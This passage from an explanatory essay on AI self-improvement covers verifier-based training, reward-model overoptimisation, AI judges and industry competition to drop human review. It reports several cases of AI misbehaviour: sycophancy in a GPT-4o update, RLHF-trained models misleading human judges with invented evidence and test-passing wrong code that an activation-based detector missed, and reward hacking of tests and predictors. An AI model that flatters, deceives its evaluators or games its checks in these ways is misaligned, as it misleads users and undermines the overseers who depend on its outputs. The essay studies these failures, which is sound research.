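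Clark gave more of his reasons the following May in *Import AI 455* (2026), where he put the chance of AI research and development with no human involvement by the end of 2028 at 60% or more. Weston and Foerster want human researchers involved partly to find the next big change of approach, but Clark thinks the field rarely depends on such changes. In his view, most progress comes from making a working system larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and AI is already very good at much of that work. A system with few original ideas could therefore still improve itself, though more slowly than a more inventive one.

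Some of Clark's own evidence supports Weston and Foerster, at least for now. He observes that when AI has advanced mathematics or computer science, it has often worked with people. In one project, mathematicians directed a Gemini model at about 700 open problems associated with Paul Erdős. They obtained 13 solutions and judged one to be of some wider interest. Clark also gives a reason to keep people involved even if they slow progress. If a method of keeping AI systems aligned with human intentions worked 99.9% of the time in each generation, and nobody repaired the failures, the chance of having no failures in 500 generations would be about 61%.

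Competition could still push people out. Suppose two companies improve their systems in monthly cycles and human review adds a week to each cycle. If one company drops the review, it can improve its system faster, which gives its rival a reason to do the same, even if both would have preferred to keep it. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) quotes Jacob Coxon, who worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, as writing when he resigned that both companies "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives".

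*Racing to Ruin*, a paper by researchers at MIT and Columbia that Clark summarises in *Import AI 468* (2026), models two firms developing a technology. The further they take it, the more they risk a disaster that would wipe out both firms' profits. When each can monitor the other well, both eventually stop, but each would rather stop second, after confirming that its rival has stopped. If trust is low enough, neither stops in time and disaster is certain. At intermediate levels of trust, greater transparency can make matters worse, because each firm loses less by waiting for the other to stop. The model is about halting development, not removing people from it, but a firm that keeps a slow human review takes a similar risk that its rival will not do the same. Consistent with this, Anthropic urged a pause across the whole industry when it warned in June that AI might soon improve itself without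 meaningful human involvement, according to Fortune (2026).

The objection has less force if Weston and Foerster are right that research goes faster with people involved, because a company that removed them would fall behind its competitors. But competition would favor keeping people only while they contribute more than they slow the work down. Weston and Foerster expect AI to outpace people in more and more areas, and expect successful co-improvement to end in a superintelligence able to improve itself. They still want people to remain a necessary part of every kind of decision. Speed would no longer be a reason to include people at that stage, and a company that included them for safety would want assurance that its rivals were doing the same.

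## Improvement without human feedback on tasks with checkable answers

A company gains from taking people out of its research only if its systems keep improving without them. Several systems have improved without people rating their outputs, some of them greatly. The clear cases all involve tasks such as board games, maths problems and short programs, where outputs can be checked without human judgement.

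These systems all use the same loop. A model generates several answers to a problem. A checker accepts some and rejects the rest, and training makes answers like the accepted ones more likely. The loop then repeats with the improved model.

### How the checker limits the result

Suppose a model gets 30% of its answers right. Among the answers that a checker keeps, the share that are right is

p·t / [p·t + (1 − p)·f]

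where p is the share right before checking, t the chance that the checker passes a right answer, and f the chance that it passes a wrong one. A perfect checker keeps only right answers. If the checker passes every right answer but also 20% of the wrong ones, the share is 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.14), or 68%. If it passes right and wrong answers equally often, the share stays at 30%, and training on the kept answers teaches the model nothing about which ones are right.

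The same flawed checker does worse on harder problems. When the model is right only 5% of the time, about 21% of the answers the checker keeps are right.

The kind of mistake the checker makes also matters. If it passes wrong answers at random, a second round helps. A model that has learned to reproduce the first batch is right 68% of the time, and 91% of the answers kept in the second round will be right. But if the checker always passes one kind of wrong answer, such as a program that prints the expected results without calculating them, all the model's wrong answers after the first round are of that kind. The checker then passes everything in the second round, and accuracy stays at 68%.

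### Games and problems with known answers

Results in board games can be checked almost perfectly because the rules determine who won. In self-play, a program trains on games against itself. AlphaZero began by moving at random. A neural network estimated which moves were promising and which side was likely to win, and a search used those estimates to look ahead. The network then trained on the finished games to improve its estimates. According to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), AlphaZero reached a superhuman level in chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go within 24 hours, starting with only the rules. An earlier program, AlphaGo Zero, had reached a superhuman level in Go alone, also starting with only the rules.

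Self-play also gets harder at the right pace, because the opponent improves whenever the player does. But the resulting skill is narrow. *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that although AlphaZero's design could learn chess, shogi and Go, a network trained on chess cannot play Go well.

Language models have no single set of rules to play by, but some questions have known answers. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's researchers describe R1-Zero, a model that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning without imitating any example answers. It wrote 16 answers to each question. A program rewarded answers that matched the known solution or, for code, passed a set of tests, and gave a further reward for using the right format. Training then compared each answer's reward, r, with the rewards of the other answers to the same question:

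advantage = (r − group average) / group standard deviation

A right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0. If four of the 16 answers are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right answer then gets an advantage of 1.73, and training makes it more likely. Each wrong answer gets −0.58, and training makes it less likely. If all 16 are wrong, their rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the question.

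R1-Zero wrote more than five million answers in this way over 10,400 training steps. Its score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average human competitor's. Taking the most common of 16 answers to each problem raised the score to 86.7%. Its answers also grew longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches, although nobody had given it examples of this during post-training.

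DeepSeek's researchers had suspected that human demonstrations would hold the model back, partly because people often leave out the steps where they reflect on a solution and check it. A later experiment gives this some support. A model trained on a few thousand examples of readable, conversational reasoning before reinforcement learning scored only 59.0% on AIME, which the researchers attribute to the small number of examples. But it scored 71.7% on a standard test of following instructions, compared with 46.6% for R1-Zero. R1-Zero was also hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one answer. The final R1 model, which combined human examples, learned reward models and automatic checks, scored 79.8% on AIME and 83.3% on following instructions. Human data helped make the final model usable and did not prevent it from reasoning well.

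For reasoning problems, the researchers deliberately avoided learned reward models, because they had found such models prone to overoptimisation in large-scale training.

### Models that write their own problems

R1-Zero still relied on people for questions with known answers. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had a single model both write and solve the problems. Each problem involves a short program, an input and the resulting output. Given part of this, the model has to predict the output, find an input that would produce a certain output, or write a program that fits several examples. Software that runs Python programs works out the right answer, so nobody has to write one down.

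The model also earns a reward for the problems it writes. The reward is zero if the model solves a problem on every attempt or on none, because there is little to learn from it. Otherwise, the reward is the share of attempts that fail, so a problem solved on two attempts out of eight earns 0.75, and one solved on six earns 0.25. This encourages the model to write hard problems that it can sometimes solve. Zhao and colleagues started with a single program, which returned its input unchanged, and say that the model could have started without it.

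They applied the method to a seven-billion-parameter coding version of Qwen2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Its average score on coding tests rose from 56.6 to 61.6. Its average on maths tests rose from 23.9 to 39.1, even though it had practised only on programs. Its combined average of 50.4 was 1.8 points higher than the best comparable model's, which had trained on 57,000 problems selected by people.

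Human-selected problems are still useful. The best model trained on them averaged 45.8 in maths, well above the self-taught model. Zhao and colleagues' method raised the overall score of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B by 3.2 points, while an existing method that used human-selected problems raised it by 4.5. The Llama model trained with their method also occasionally wrote reasoning that concerned the researchers enough that they recommended work on safety. Rewarding correct answers in the right format does not discourage such reasoning.

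R-Zero, from Chengsong Huang and colleagues, and *J-Zero* (2026) take up the same idea, and both are described in their titles as starting from "zero data". J-Zero divides the work between a challenger, a solver and a judge. Using a model as the judge raises different problems from checking answers with Python, because the model can make errors that training can exploit.

### Models that propose improvements to other models

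Recursive self-improvement would require AI systems to get better at AI research, where checking is much more expensive. The surest way to test whether a change improves a language model is to train one with the change and measure the result. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (Lin, Wang et al., 2026) estimates that training one fairly small model takes about 45 hours on a single high-end chip. An ordinary reinforcement learning run might need results for 25,600 proposed changes, which would cost over $16 million.

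Their system, LM2LM, replaces most of these experiments with predictions. One model, Qwen3.8-27B, proposes changes to the design or training of other language models. A second, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, uses records of real experiments to predict how much each proposal would help, and the predictions serve as rewards. The researchers began with records of 100 real experiments. At three points during training, they tested some of the proposals with the highest predicted gains and added the results to the records, for a total of 200 real training runs.

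To test the trained proposer, they ran its suggestions on tasks it had not practised on. The gain from a proposal was the reduction in the target model's prediction error. For target models that write text one token at a time, the results were:

| Proposer | Average gain | Proposals that made the target model worse |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B before training | −7.9 | 70% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 6.5 | 53% |
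| GPT-6 Sol with 300 experiment records | 6.2 | 30% |
| Qwen3.8-27B after LM2LM | 17.1 | 39% |

The gains are in thousandths of a bit per byte of text. The trained model had by far the highest average, but when Lin and colleagues compared it with GPT-6 Sol, supplied with records, it did better in only about 52% of research situations. Its higher average must therefore come from some large successes. It also made more harmful proposals.

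A version of LM2LM whose records stayed fixed shows why the real experiments mattered. Its predictor picked the better of two proposals 72% of the time early in training, but only 37% of the time by the end of an extended run, which is worse than chance. The predictor had overrated one change to the way a family of models called NanoChat adjusts its weights. The change was harmful, but the proposer learned to suggest it increasingly often, until it made up 79% of the proposals for NanoChat models. When the researchers tested the change and added the result to the records, its share fell to 8%. The proposer needed evidence from outside the two models, but no person rated any proposal to provide it.

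LM2LM is still some way from recursive self-improvement. The proposer learned to improve other models, with training runs short enough to repeat hundreds of times. Lin and colleagues also tested individual proposals instead of whole research projects.

### When a model checks its own answers

If models could reliably check themselves, developers would need neither known answers nor expensive experiments. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured how well this works. They had models write 128 answers to each question, grade the answers and keep the ones with good grades. They call the resulting improvement the generation–verification gap. When the measure of quality is accuracy, it is

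gap = accuracy of the kept answers − accuracy of all the answers

In the earlier example, the checker that passes 20% of wrong answers produces a gap of 38 percentage points, and the uninformative checker produces no gap.

Larger models generally closed more of the gap between their accuracy and a perfect score, at least with the more reliable grading methods. The smallest models mostly gained nothing on maths problems, even when they answered a fair number correctly. Gains also depended on the kind of task. The largest Qwen2 model answered 41% of factual questions correctly, and grading its own answers improved this by less than one percentage point, because if a model never learned a fact, grading an answer about it is no easier than writing one.

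On four-by-four Sudoku puzzles, only the largest models benefited from checking their own work. Self-checking raised the largest Qwen2 model's score from about 9% to 26%, while the smaller Qwen2 models gained almost nothing. Checking a completed puzzle is much easier than solving one, so even a task that is easy to check in principle can be too hard for a particular model to check.

The gains also ran out quickly when Song and colleagues repeated the process on school maths problems. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, and larger models took about as many rounds as smaller ones. The data-processing argument gives a reason to expect this, since no new information entered the loop.

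Removing even the model's own check can lead to model collapse, which Shumailov and colleagues described in 2024. For example, suppose 1% of human-written solutions use an unusual but valid method, and a model that has learned to imitate them writes 100 solutions to train its successor. The chance that none uses the method is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, and in that case the successor has no examples to learn it from. The method can disappear this way in any generation, and the loop has no way to restore it.

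Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied the same year that models avoid collapse if developers keep the real data. In the example, the original solutions would still contain the unusual method, so a later model could learn it again. Song and colleagues also cite work in which a reliable checker prevented collapse. Warnings about collapse therefore apply to careless use of synthetic data, and don't show that a system such as R1-Zero, which checks every answer against a known solution, will get worse. But keeping old data only prevents decline, and producing improvement is harder.

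### Whether models can correct themselves

Early studies of whether a model can improve an answer by reviewing it, without further training, had discouraging results. A 2023 paper by Jie Huang and colleagues was titled *Large language models cannot self-correct reasoning yet*. Another paper from that year, by Gladys Tyen and colleagues, reported that models could correct reasoning errors but not find them, which suggests that the difficulty lies mainly in checking.

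Models have become better at correcting their own answers, but outside feedback still helps. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) compares models' attempts to improve flawed responses with and without feedback about the flaw. On 1,000 naturalistic examples, a large model resolved 70% of the problems without feedback and 89% with it. A small model went from 26% to 53%. On a second set of examples, whose flaws the researchers had introduced, the large model resolved 86% on its own, and feedback added only nine points.

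Accurate feedback helps only if the model uses it. *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models do so under favourable conditions. Whenever a model gave a wrong answer, GPT-4.1 mini explained the mistake, with access to the correct answer and, where one existed, the full solution. The researchers masked the final answer in these explanations. The first model then tried again, up to ten times in all.

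Across nine tasks, the models usually improved quickly over the first few attempts, then leveled off below the score they would have reached by using all the feedback. On AIME problems, even the best models were 15 to 25 percentage points below that score. The models also did surprisingly badly on multiple-choice questions, where they could have ruled out the options one by one. Many kept returning to one or two answers they had already been told were wrong.

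The researchers then examined the questions that two versions of Claude 3.7 never got right. They attributed 63% to 100% of these failures, depending on the task and the version, to the model not using clear and accurate feedback. Some of these percentages rest on very few questions, since the AIME set has only 30. Most of the other failures came from faults in the feedback. The models' confidence, their familiarity with the subject and the number of steps in the problem did not explain why they failed to use feedback. Having a model write 25 new answers and discard any it had already tried helped, but didn't remove the problem.

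Feedback that included explanations raised Llama 4 Maverick's AIME score to 73%, from about 47% when the model was told only that its answer was wrong. The study gave all feedback in the prompt and did not change the models' weights, and Jiang and colleagues suggest that further training could make models more receptive. The models are also more than a year old. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a system will change its behaviour once someone correctly explains its mistake.

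### What people still supplied

The systems that improved without human ratings all depended on other human work.

| System | What checked the outputs | What people supplied |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | The rules of the game | The games, and the design of the network and search |
| R1-Zero | Known answers and test cases | Most of the pretraining text, the choice of questions and the reward |
| Absolute Zero | A program that runs Python code | A pretrained model, three types of problem, instructions for writing problems and one starting program |
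| LM2LM | Predictions, corrected by real training runs | Pretrained models, a collection of known techniques, the first experiments and the measure of success |

Pretraining text is by far the largest contribution to the language models. DeepSeek's base model learned from 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books, including a great deal of mathematics and code. Some of the web pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models, so even this text did not come entirely from people.

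The phrase "zero data" therefore describes only the last stage of training. That stage works without human feedback, which is strong evidence that not every improvement needs a person to judge the output, but weak evidence that a system could have reached the same point without people. The system also did not choose what would count as success in any of these cases. Yang and colleagues would not regard this as an objection, since their definition of self-improvement allows people to start the process.

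### New abilities or better use of old ones

Researchers also disagree about whether this kind of training gives a model new abilities or only helps it more reliably produce answers it could already have found with enough attempts. If the second view is right, improvement should slow once the model reliably finds those answers.

Pass@k measures the share of questions a model solves at least once in k attempts. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of solving one question on each attempt and a 1% chance of solving another. Training raises its chance on the first question to 80% but lowers its chance on the second to zero. The average score on a single attempt rises from 3% to 40%. With 100 attempts, the original model would have a 99% chance of solving the first question and a 63% chance of solving the second, for an average of 81%. The trained model would average only 50%, because it can no longer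 solve the second question.

Song and colleagues found this pattern in models that graded their own answers. Over repeated rounds, the models did better when they had few attempts and worse when they had many, perhaps because they failed to recognise answers that were rare but correct. The finding may not carry over to a system like R1-Zero, because a checker with access to the right answer will not reject it for being unusual.

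DeepSeek's researchers say that the base model already had substantial potential, and that pretraining enabled it to produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from. But they also say that the trained model developed more advanced strategies. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, the same method added about 10 points to the Qwen coding model and 3 to Llama, so the gain depends heavily on the starting model.

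LM2LM provides some evidence that training can do more than sharpen a model's existing abilities. On average, one proposal from the trained model gained 17.1, while the best of four proposals from the untrained model gained 11.4. Picking the best of four untrained proposals was not enough to match the trained model, though picking the best of 400 might have been.

AlphaZero shows why the number of attempts matters. Random play could in principle produce a brilliant game, but no one could wait long enough for it. A method that makes a practically unreachable answer routine has, for users' purposes, given the system a new ability. The sharpening view is more useful as a prediction about where progress will slow, and testing that prediction would require very large numbers of attempts.

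### Whether a lack of human data would stop progress

These results don't show what happens when AI systems go beyond what people know and have no more human work to learn from. *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), from the research group Forethought, argues that this lack of data would slow self-improvement but not stop it. The paper considers a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve AI software faster and faster while the amount of computing hardware grows only slowly.

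One reason to expect a slowdown is that developers have so far improved training data by drawing on skills people already have. They filter out poor web pages, pay experts for demonstrations and build exercises from existing software. Once a system is better than the experts, it has to create data better than anything people could provide. Forethought thinks a system could do this by working longer on each example or by setting itself harder problems with answers it can check, but expects this to be more difficult than drawing on human skills.

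The other reason is that little has been written about new techniques. Today's models learned about the Transformer, the network design behind most language models, from millions of articles, tutorials and programs. If an AI system invented a replacement, its successors would have only a few AI-written descriptions to learn from, and models need many more examples than people do. A system might match human researchers on existing techniques and then fall behind them on the techniques it had just invented. Forethought calls this a "paradigm tax" and expects systems to deal with it by generating their own examples or finding ways to learn from fewer of them.

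Forethought argues that neither obstacle would prevent progress from accelerating, because each would slow every stage by about the same proportion. Suppose three successive advances would have taken 10, 7 and 4.9 months. If missing data makes each take 50% longer, they take 15, 10.5 and about 7.4 months, but each is still faster than the last. Forethought would be surprised if such problems more than doubled the total time.

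The conclusion depends on the penalty not growing too quickly. If missing data made the first advance take 1.5 times as long, the second 2.5 times and the third four times, they would take 15, 17.5 and 19.6 months, and progress would slow down. Forethought expects a constant penalty because every new technique arrives without a body of writing about it, so the penalty should be no larger for the third than for the first. This is plausible for the missing writing but less clear for checking, which may take more resources as the systems under test grow larger. Forethought counts the resources needed for experiments as a limit on computing power, and accepts that such a limit could very plausibly prevent the explosion.

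It is also less confident about the period before AI can do AI research unaided. There is plenty of data about programming but little about research judgement, and skills a model learns on one kind of task still transfer poorly to others. Developers might have to collect data on most parts of a researcher's job, which could cause a significant delay. LM2LM is an early attempt to teach some research judgement, and it needed only 200 experiments.

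LM2LM could do this because the error in predicting unseen text measured whether a proposal had worked. Lin and colleagues warn that a change that reduces this error may not make a model safe or more broadly useful. Forethought's argument likewise depends on an AI system continuing to find checks for the qualities it is trying to improve. More computation and experiments would help with qualities that a test can measure, but a system could keep passing its tests without getting better at what people wanted from it.

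## Improvement on tasks that only people can judge

No program can grade a condolence letter, career advice or the tone of a complaint to a landlord, so a person has to read and judge the result. In training, a reward model replaces that reader by predicting their judgment. This can fail because the model predicts badly, or because readers approve of answers that are bad for them. New ratings from readers can fix bad predictions, but if readers approve of the wrong things, more ratings only train the system to please them.

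### How quality rises and then falls

A reward model is most reliable on answers similar to those raters have already compared. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses length as an example. If longer answers are usually better in the training data, a reward model may learn that longer is always better. The language model can then raise its score by writing answers far longer than any the raters compared, and past some point the extra length makes the answers worse.

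Measuring this with people would take a huge number of votes, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with six billion parameters in place of human raters to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models on up to 90,000 of those labels, then optimised a language model against these. Since the large model could score any answer, they could treat its score as true quality and track it throughout the optimisation.

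They measured how far the language model had moved from its starting point as d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence. They tried both reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, in which a model writes n answers and the reward model picks its favourite. The gain in true quality, R, followed these curves:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − β·d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β·log d)

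The constants α and β depend on the reward model and its training data. Roughly, α sets the early gains and β sets how quickly the reward model's errors reduce them. Larger reward models had a smaller β.

With α = 1 and β = 0.5, chosen for easy arithmetic, the formula for reinforcement learning gives a gain of 1 at d = 1. The gain peaks at 1.36 where log d = α/β − 1, a distance of about 2.7. It falls to 0.98 at d = 5 and to zero at about d = 7.4. Beyond that, the trained model is worse than the one the developers started with. The reward model's score keeps rising, so developers can't detect the decline from it.

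Quality falls only when the language model reaches unfamiliar answers on which the reward model is systematically wrong, and Gao and colleagues think this caused most of the decline they saw. Random error in the scores cannot explain the fall, because it makes the score exaggerate progress but quality still rises with the score. For example, if a third of the variation in scores is noise, an answer that scores three points above average will typically be only two points better than average.

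More labels helped only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many labels made a difference, but training four times on the same labels did not. The usual penalty for drifting from the starting model worked like stopping training early. It kept the language model from drifting as far, but did not improve its quality at a given distance. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

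Dropping the separate reward model does not solve the problem. Direct alignment methods train the language model directly on the votes, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve from reinforcement learning also fitted these methods well, with GPT-4's preferences as the measure of quality. Correcting for length did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse. A model that can no longer gain by writing more may exploit something else.

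Nor can they escape it cheaply by collecting more votes of the same kind. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a limit on the gain that grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the divergence that developers allow. Letting the model drift further helps until K is about log M, after which the votes are the constraint. The problem resembles looking for the tallest person in a crowd. A bigger crowd has a taller tallest person, but each extra centimetre takes many more people.

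By this formula, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit by only about 40%. Doubling the limit would take 600⁴ comparisons, or about 130 billion. Aouad and colleagues tested the formula over the range from 600 to 300,000, with a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of raters, and it fitted closely. For their smallest reward model, growth in proportion to log M fitted almost as well, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the square root. Their theory assumes that developers choose which answers to compare before knowing anything about the answers' quality, so it does not cover developers who look at what the model has started doing and ask people about that.

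### New votes on new answers

Suppose a model has begun writing five-page replies because its reward model scores longer replies higher. If raters compare some of these replies with shorter ones, the reward model can learn that five pages is too long. To score higher, the language model then has to improve its replies or exploit a different flaw in the reward model. Christiano and colleagues' Pong agent received no such correction, because it learned to rally endlessly after its feedback had stopped.

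Gao and colleagues extended their formula to this case. If developers cover the distance d in k equal stages and train a new reward model on fresh labels at each stage, the gain becomes

R(d) = d(α − β·log d + β·log k)

With the same α and β as before, one extra round of labels halfway makes a large difference:

| Distance from the starting model | Gain with one round of labels | Gain with new labels halfway |
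|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.31 | 2.00 |
| 2.7 | 1.36 | 2.30 |
| 5 | 0.98 | 2.71 |
| 7.4 | 0.00 | 2.56 |
| 10 | −1.51 | 1.95 |

The turning point moves from 2.7 to 5.4. Each reward model now guides the language model over only half the distance, so the answers it scores are closer to those it was trained on. The formula assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that distances add up. Under this formula, developers could raise the peak indefinitely by adding rounds, and Gao and colleagues say the formula must break down at some point.

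Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF and collected new labels on 1,000 instructions in each round, again using a reward model in place of human raters. With only one round, the language model's true score fell below zero once the model had moved far enough from its starting point. When they added labels each round, kept all the old ones and restarted from the original model, the score stayed positive at the same distance.

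Improvement slowed after about three rounds, and a little overoptimisation remained after four. Models trained further from an overoptimised version often failed to recover, even though later reward models were better. New feedback therefore helps more if it comes before a model has learned to exploit the old feedback.

These experiments are good evidence that the labels should be updated, but a model supplied the labels in all of them, so they cannot show that the labels have to come from people.

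### Whether AI judges can replace raters

Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) describes an assistant trained without any human labels for harmful answers. Instead, a model labeled the answers using principles that people wrote. One aim was to let developers change the objective without collecting new human labels. If they decided that the assistant should explain its refusals instead of dodging the question, they could edit a principle and have the model relabel the answers.

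The method relies on the model to interpret the principles people wrote. A principle that advice should be honest but kind doesn't specify how bluntly to tell someone that their novel is dull. The model will settle that question even if the people who wrote the principle never considered it, and they would have to read some of the model's judgements to find out how it did so.

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) found in a direct comparison that AI feedback worked about as well as human feedback for summarising, helpful conversation and harmless conversation. Models trained with AI feedback also did better than a model that had only imitated demonstrations, even when the judge was no larger than the model being trained, or was that same model before the feedback training began. In the last case the judge has no new information about what people want, so the model probably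 improved because it was better at recognising good answers than at writing them.

These results are the best evidence that people need not vote on every pair, but they are weaker evidence that people need not vote at all. An AI judge that matches human feedback on three familiar tasks may not match it on the next one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) explains that AI feedback replaces people's preference probabilities with the AI judge's, and that its value depends on how closely the two agree.

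Checking that agreement takes some human votes. Suppose an AI judge prefers the longer answer in 70% of pairs, and people who vote on 500 of the same pairs prefer it in 58%. Another hundred thousand AI votes would only measure the 70% more precisely. With the 500 human votes, developers can correct for the 12-point difference. The same survey cites 2026 research on combining plentiful, biased AI labels with a few good human ones.

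An AI judge can also go out of date. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) uses a weaker model's judgements to train a stronger one. This worked well on a fixed set of answers, but when the stronger model kept producing new ones, the judgements became less reliable because the answers looked less and less like those the judge had learned from. The paper concludes that the judge may need continual updating. An AI judge can label new answers instantly, but doing so does not teach it what people think of them.

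Self-rewarding models, which Yuan and colleagues introduced in 2024, go further by having the same model write and judge the answers in each round. Tayal and colleagues say the gains can compound, but that they are limited by the quality of the judging and that the model may amplify its own biases. A small bias can grow quickly. Suppose half of a model's answers are long, length has no effect on quality, and the model picks the longer answer 60% of the time when a pair differs in length. If each new version copies the chosen answers, 55% will be long after one round and 89% after ten, even though the model judged the chosen answers to be better in every round.

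People still supply the starting model and the description of a good answer in the judge's instructions, and someone outside the loop has to notice if the answers are getting worse. How soon gains level off will vary with the task. Song and colleagues' models stopped improving within two or three rounds on school maths, but a plateau would be harder to see in writing and advice, which have no answer key.

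The rubrics that Lambert describes narrow what the AI judge has to decide. In his museum example, it is easier to judge whether a proposal names exactly five artefacts than whether it is good. But a proposal could name five fascinating artefacts from five cultures and satisfy every item about number and variety, even if one of the artefacts never existed. If the rubric has no item on whether the artefacts are real, training won't penalize the model for inventing them.

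People, or a model they have instructed, supply the criteria in a rubric, and someone has to add more when answers meet them without being good. Gains should stop once the model satisfies every criterion, and quality may then fall if the model neglects whatever the rubric leaves out. The same reasoning applies to Gao and colleagues' curves, but the curves for rubrics may not have the same shape.

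### When people approve of the wrong answers

All these methods treat human judgement as the standard to match, yet people make predictable mistakes. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists several, including a preference for longer answers and for fluent answers that are wrong. Raters' standards can also drift. Fact-checking, expert labels and regular calibration tasks can reduce these errors, but they make each vote slower and more expensive.

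OpenAI had a public failure of this kind after releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, on April 25, 2025. The new version flattered users, and OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says it also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Researchers call such behaviour sycophancy. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28.

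The update included several changes that had each looked beneficial on its own. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company's explanation that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check".

Adding a new signal to the reward can unintentionally favor flattery over honesty. Suppose the main reward model scores an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while users' votes score them 0.3 and 0.7. If the main model counts for 80% of the reward and the votes for the rest, the honest answer wins by 0.70 to 0.54. If the main model's share falls to 40% and the scores stay the same, the flattering answer wins by 0.62 to 0.50.

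OpenAI tested the update before releasing it, but its automated evaluations missed the sycophancy. In A/B tests, which show different versions of a product to different groups of users, people responded well to the update. The company also asked experts to try each new model, a process it called "vibe checks" in a passage that Simon Willison highlighted on his blog. Some of these testers thought the model seemed slightly off. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that they were told to focus on tone and style, but not explicitly told to look for sycophancy, and that the favourable user tests persuaded OpenAI to release the update. Users complained after the release.

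The expert testers and the users who complained were right, so human feedback did not fail entirely. OpenAI gave more weight to quick reactions, which were easier to count. It promised in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, to weight users' long-term satisfaction heavily in future.

People can easily recognise flattery once someone points it out. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied a worse case, in which people could not tell that the answers were wrong. They trained one model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. They paid people to judge both models' output before and after reinforcement learning. The people judging answers had three minutes for each one. Those judging programs, all students with Python experience, had ten minutes for each and could run their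 own tests.

For the questions, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, one trained on judgements on this task and a general one trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare models. They had too few human judgements to train a reward model for programming. They had found that their judges relied on a few simple tests of their own, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests available.

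| Training signal | Rise in human approval, percentage points | Wrong answers that people accepted, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgements of this question task | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| General votes from Chatbot Arena | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Two simple tests of each program | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, while correctness barely improved. After training, the models were more persuasive: the question-answering model made more consistent arguments for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and that passed the judges' own tests even when it was wrong. The judges worked at least as hard on this code as on programs written before training.

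Wen and colleagues tested whether a program could catch what the judges missed. They adapted a detector that reads a model's internal activity. The detector had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than guessing on their own programming model.

The study is limited because its models were small and are now old, its judges had little time, and its programming result comes from using two easy tests as a substitute for human votes. But those tests are in effect a very short rubric, so the result is still informative about rubrics. The model learned to pass the tests without solving the problem.

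Wen and colleagues also trained models on actual correctness. These models became more accurate and misled people far less often when they were wrong, so reinforcement learning itself did not cause the problem. The correct answers to the reading questions also came from people, who worked in groups of three to five with no time limit, which suggests that human judgments that are unreliable after three minutes can be reliable after an hour.

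### Feedback that improves a system

Gao and colleagues note that their experiments do not model any difference between the labels and what people want. New votes bring a reward model closer to the raters' judgments, which helps when the raters are right. In Wen and colleagues' study, asking the same hurried judges about the latest answers would have made the reward model better at predicting the judges' mistakes. An AI judge trained to agree with them would have learned the same mistakes, and its agreement with people would have looked like success.

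Feedback improves a system when the person or program giving it can tell a better answer from one that only looks better. A quick vote may be enough for a short reply about tone, since the reader's reaction is a large part of what matters. But a thumbs-up on a plan to resign shows only that the user liked reading it. Six months later, the same user may know whether it was good advice. Silver and Sutton object to judging an action before seeing its consequences, and their objection applies as much to a user's vote as to an expert's.

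This partly supports both sides. People who want less human feedback are right that a large supply of quick votes can make a system worse, and that AI judges can make most routine comparisons. But every remedy that worked or looks promising relies on slower human judgement, such as a carefully written principle, a few hundred votes to check an AI judge, or a tester whose doubts can delay a release. AI assistance may reduce the effort such judgement takes, for example by having models debate an answer in front of the person who decides.

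Developers also need to keep some of that judgement out of training. Once a model trains on a measure, its score may rise because its work has improved or because it has become better at winning approval, and developers can tell which only from a separate assessment. OpenAI had such an assessment from its expert testers but released the update anyway.

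## What happened when AI agents trained models on people's votes

In *RSI Arena*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected votes from real people and gave them to AI agents instead of engineers. The agents decided what the votes meant and how to train on them. Huang and colleagues see this as a step toward "recursive self-improvement with human feedback", in which agents develop models and users' judgements guide what to improve. This is still an aim, because the agents trained a separate, smaller model, and no improved model went on to do research.

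### Six days without votes

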